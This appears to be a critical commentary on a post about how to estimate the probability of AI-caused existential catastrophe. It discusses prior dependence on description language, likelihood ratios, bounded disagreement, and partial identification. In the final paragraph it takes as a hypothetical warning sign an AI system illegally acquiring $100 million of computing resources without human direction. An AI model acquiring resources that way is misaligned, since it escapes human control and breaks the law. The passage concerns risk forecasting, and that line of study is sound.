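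The inequality is correct, but it assumes that the two languages favour opposite groups, which the post suggests but doesn't show. Two languages can give the same odds even if translating between them takes many bits. This happens, for example, if high-risk and low-risk models take 100 and 120 bits in one language and 1,100 and 1,120 in the other. The invariance theorem limits how much the odds can differ between languages, but it doesn't imply that they differ at all. The formula also keeps p_H and p_L fixed, although a new language would usually change the weights of the models within each group.

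The post's other main assumption is that the evidence so far fits both groups of models about equally well, so it can't correct the prior. Whether that's true depends on what the high-risk models predict. If they put the risk at 10% a year and the low-risk models put it at 0.1%, twenty years without a catastrophe favour the low-risk group by about 8 to 1. Those years are uninformative only if the high-risk models predict that the danger begins later, for example once AI systems reach some level of ability.

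An event can also be unprecedented and still have a well-supported probability. Astronomers on a planet that no asteroid has ever hit could predict an impact from the laws of motion. The post accepts this but argues that people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. But models of AI risk also include claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and there is plenty of evidence about those. The post's argument works only if the rival models include the same claims about these subjects and differ only about the catastrophe. Some may, but this needs an argument for each pair of models.

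According to the post, some evidence will drive people further apart. If an AI system finds many security flaws, one side may conclude that its abilities are outrunning human control, while the other sees a warning that will lead to better regulation. The post models this disagreement as a random walk that may never end in agreement. However, if two reasoners compare the same two fully specified models, each observation changes their odds by the same factor, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the language, a fact the post uses in its first proof. The reasoners can move in opposite directions about whole groups of models if they weight the members differently. Even then, if translating between their languages takes at most c bits in either direction, their log odds can never differ by more than 2c bits. A disagreement that large could still matter a great deal, but it can't keep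 growing as an unrestricted random walk can.

The definition of the catastrophe can also depend on the language. A common definition of an existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No program can recognise this reliably by simulating a future for a finite time, because humanity might recover just after the simulation stops. The post proves that every such program has some minimum probability of error. This minimum halves with each extra bit of program length, so for a program of 1,000 bits it could be around 2^(−1,000). But the post also shows that correctly classifying every simple future would require information that no computation can supply. These limits don't apply to a definition that can be checked at a fixed date, such as fewer than 5,000 people being alive in 2100.

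The post compares its problem to partial identification, as in the disease survey. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) presents the economic theory of partial identification as a way to make decisions when the evidence doesn't settle which theory is right. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) encourages policymakers to use tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability of catastrophe. Bostrom already does something like this. According to the post, he works out the best policy for probabilities from 1% to 99% instead of defending one number.

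The post proposes that people with rival models agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on how seeing it should change their estimates. One of its examples is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources illegally and without human direction. If the chance of this happening within five years is 50% under high-risk models and 5% under low-risk models, seeing it in that time would favour the high-risk models by 10 to 1, and not seeing it would favour the low-risk models by 1.9 to 1.
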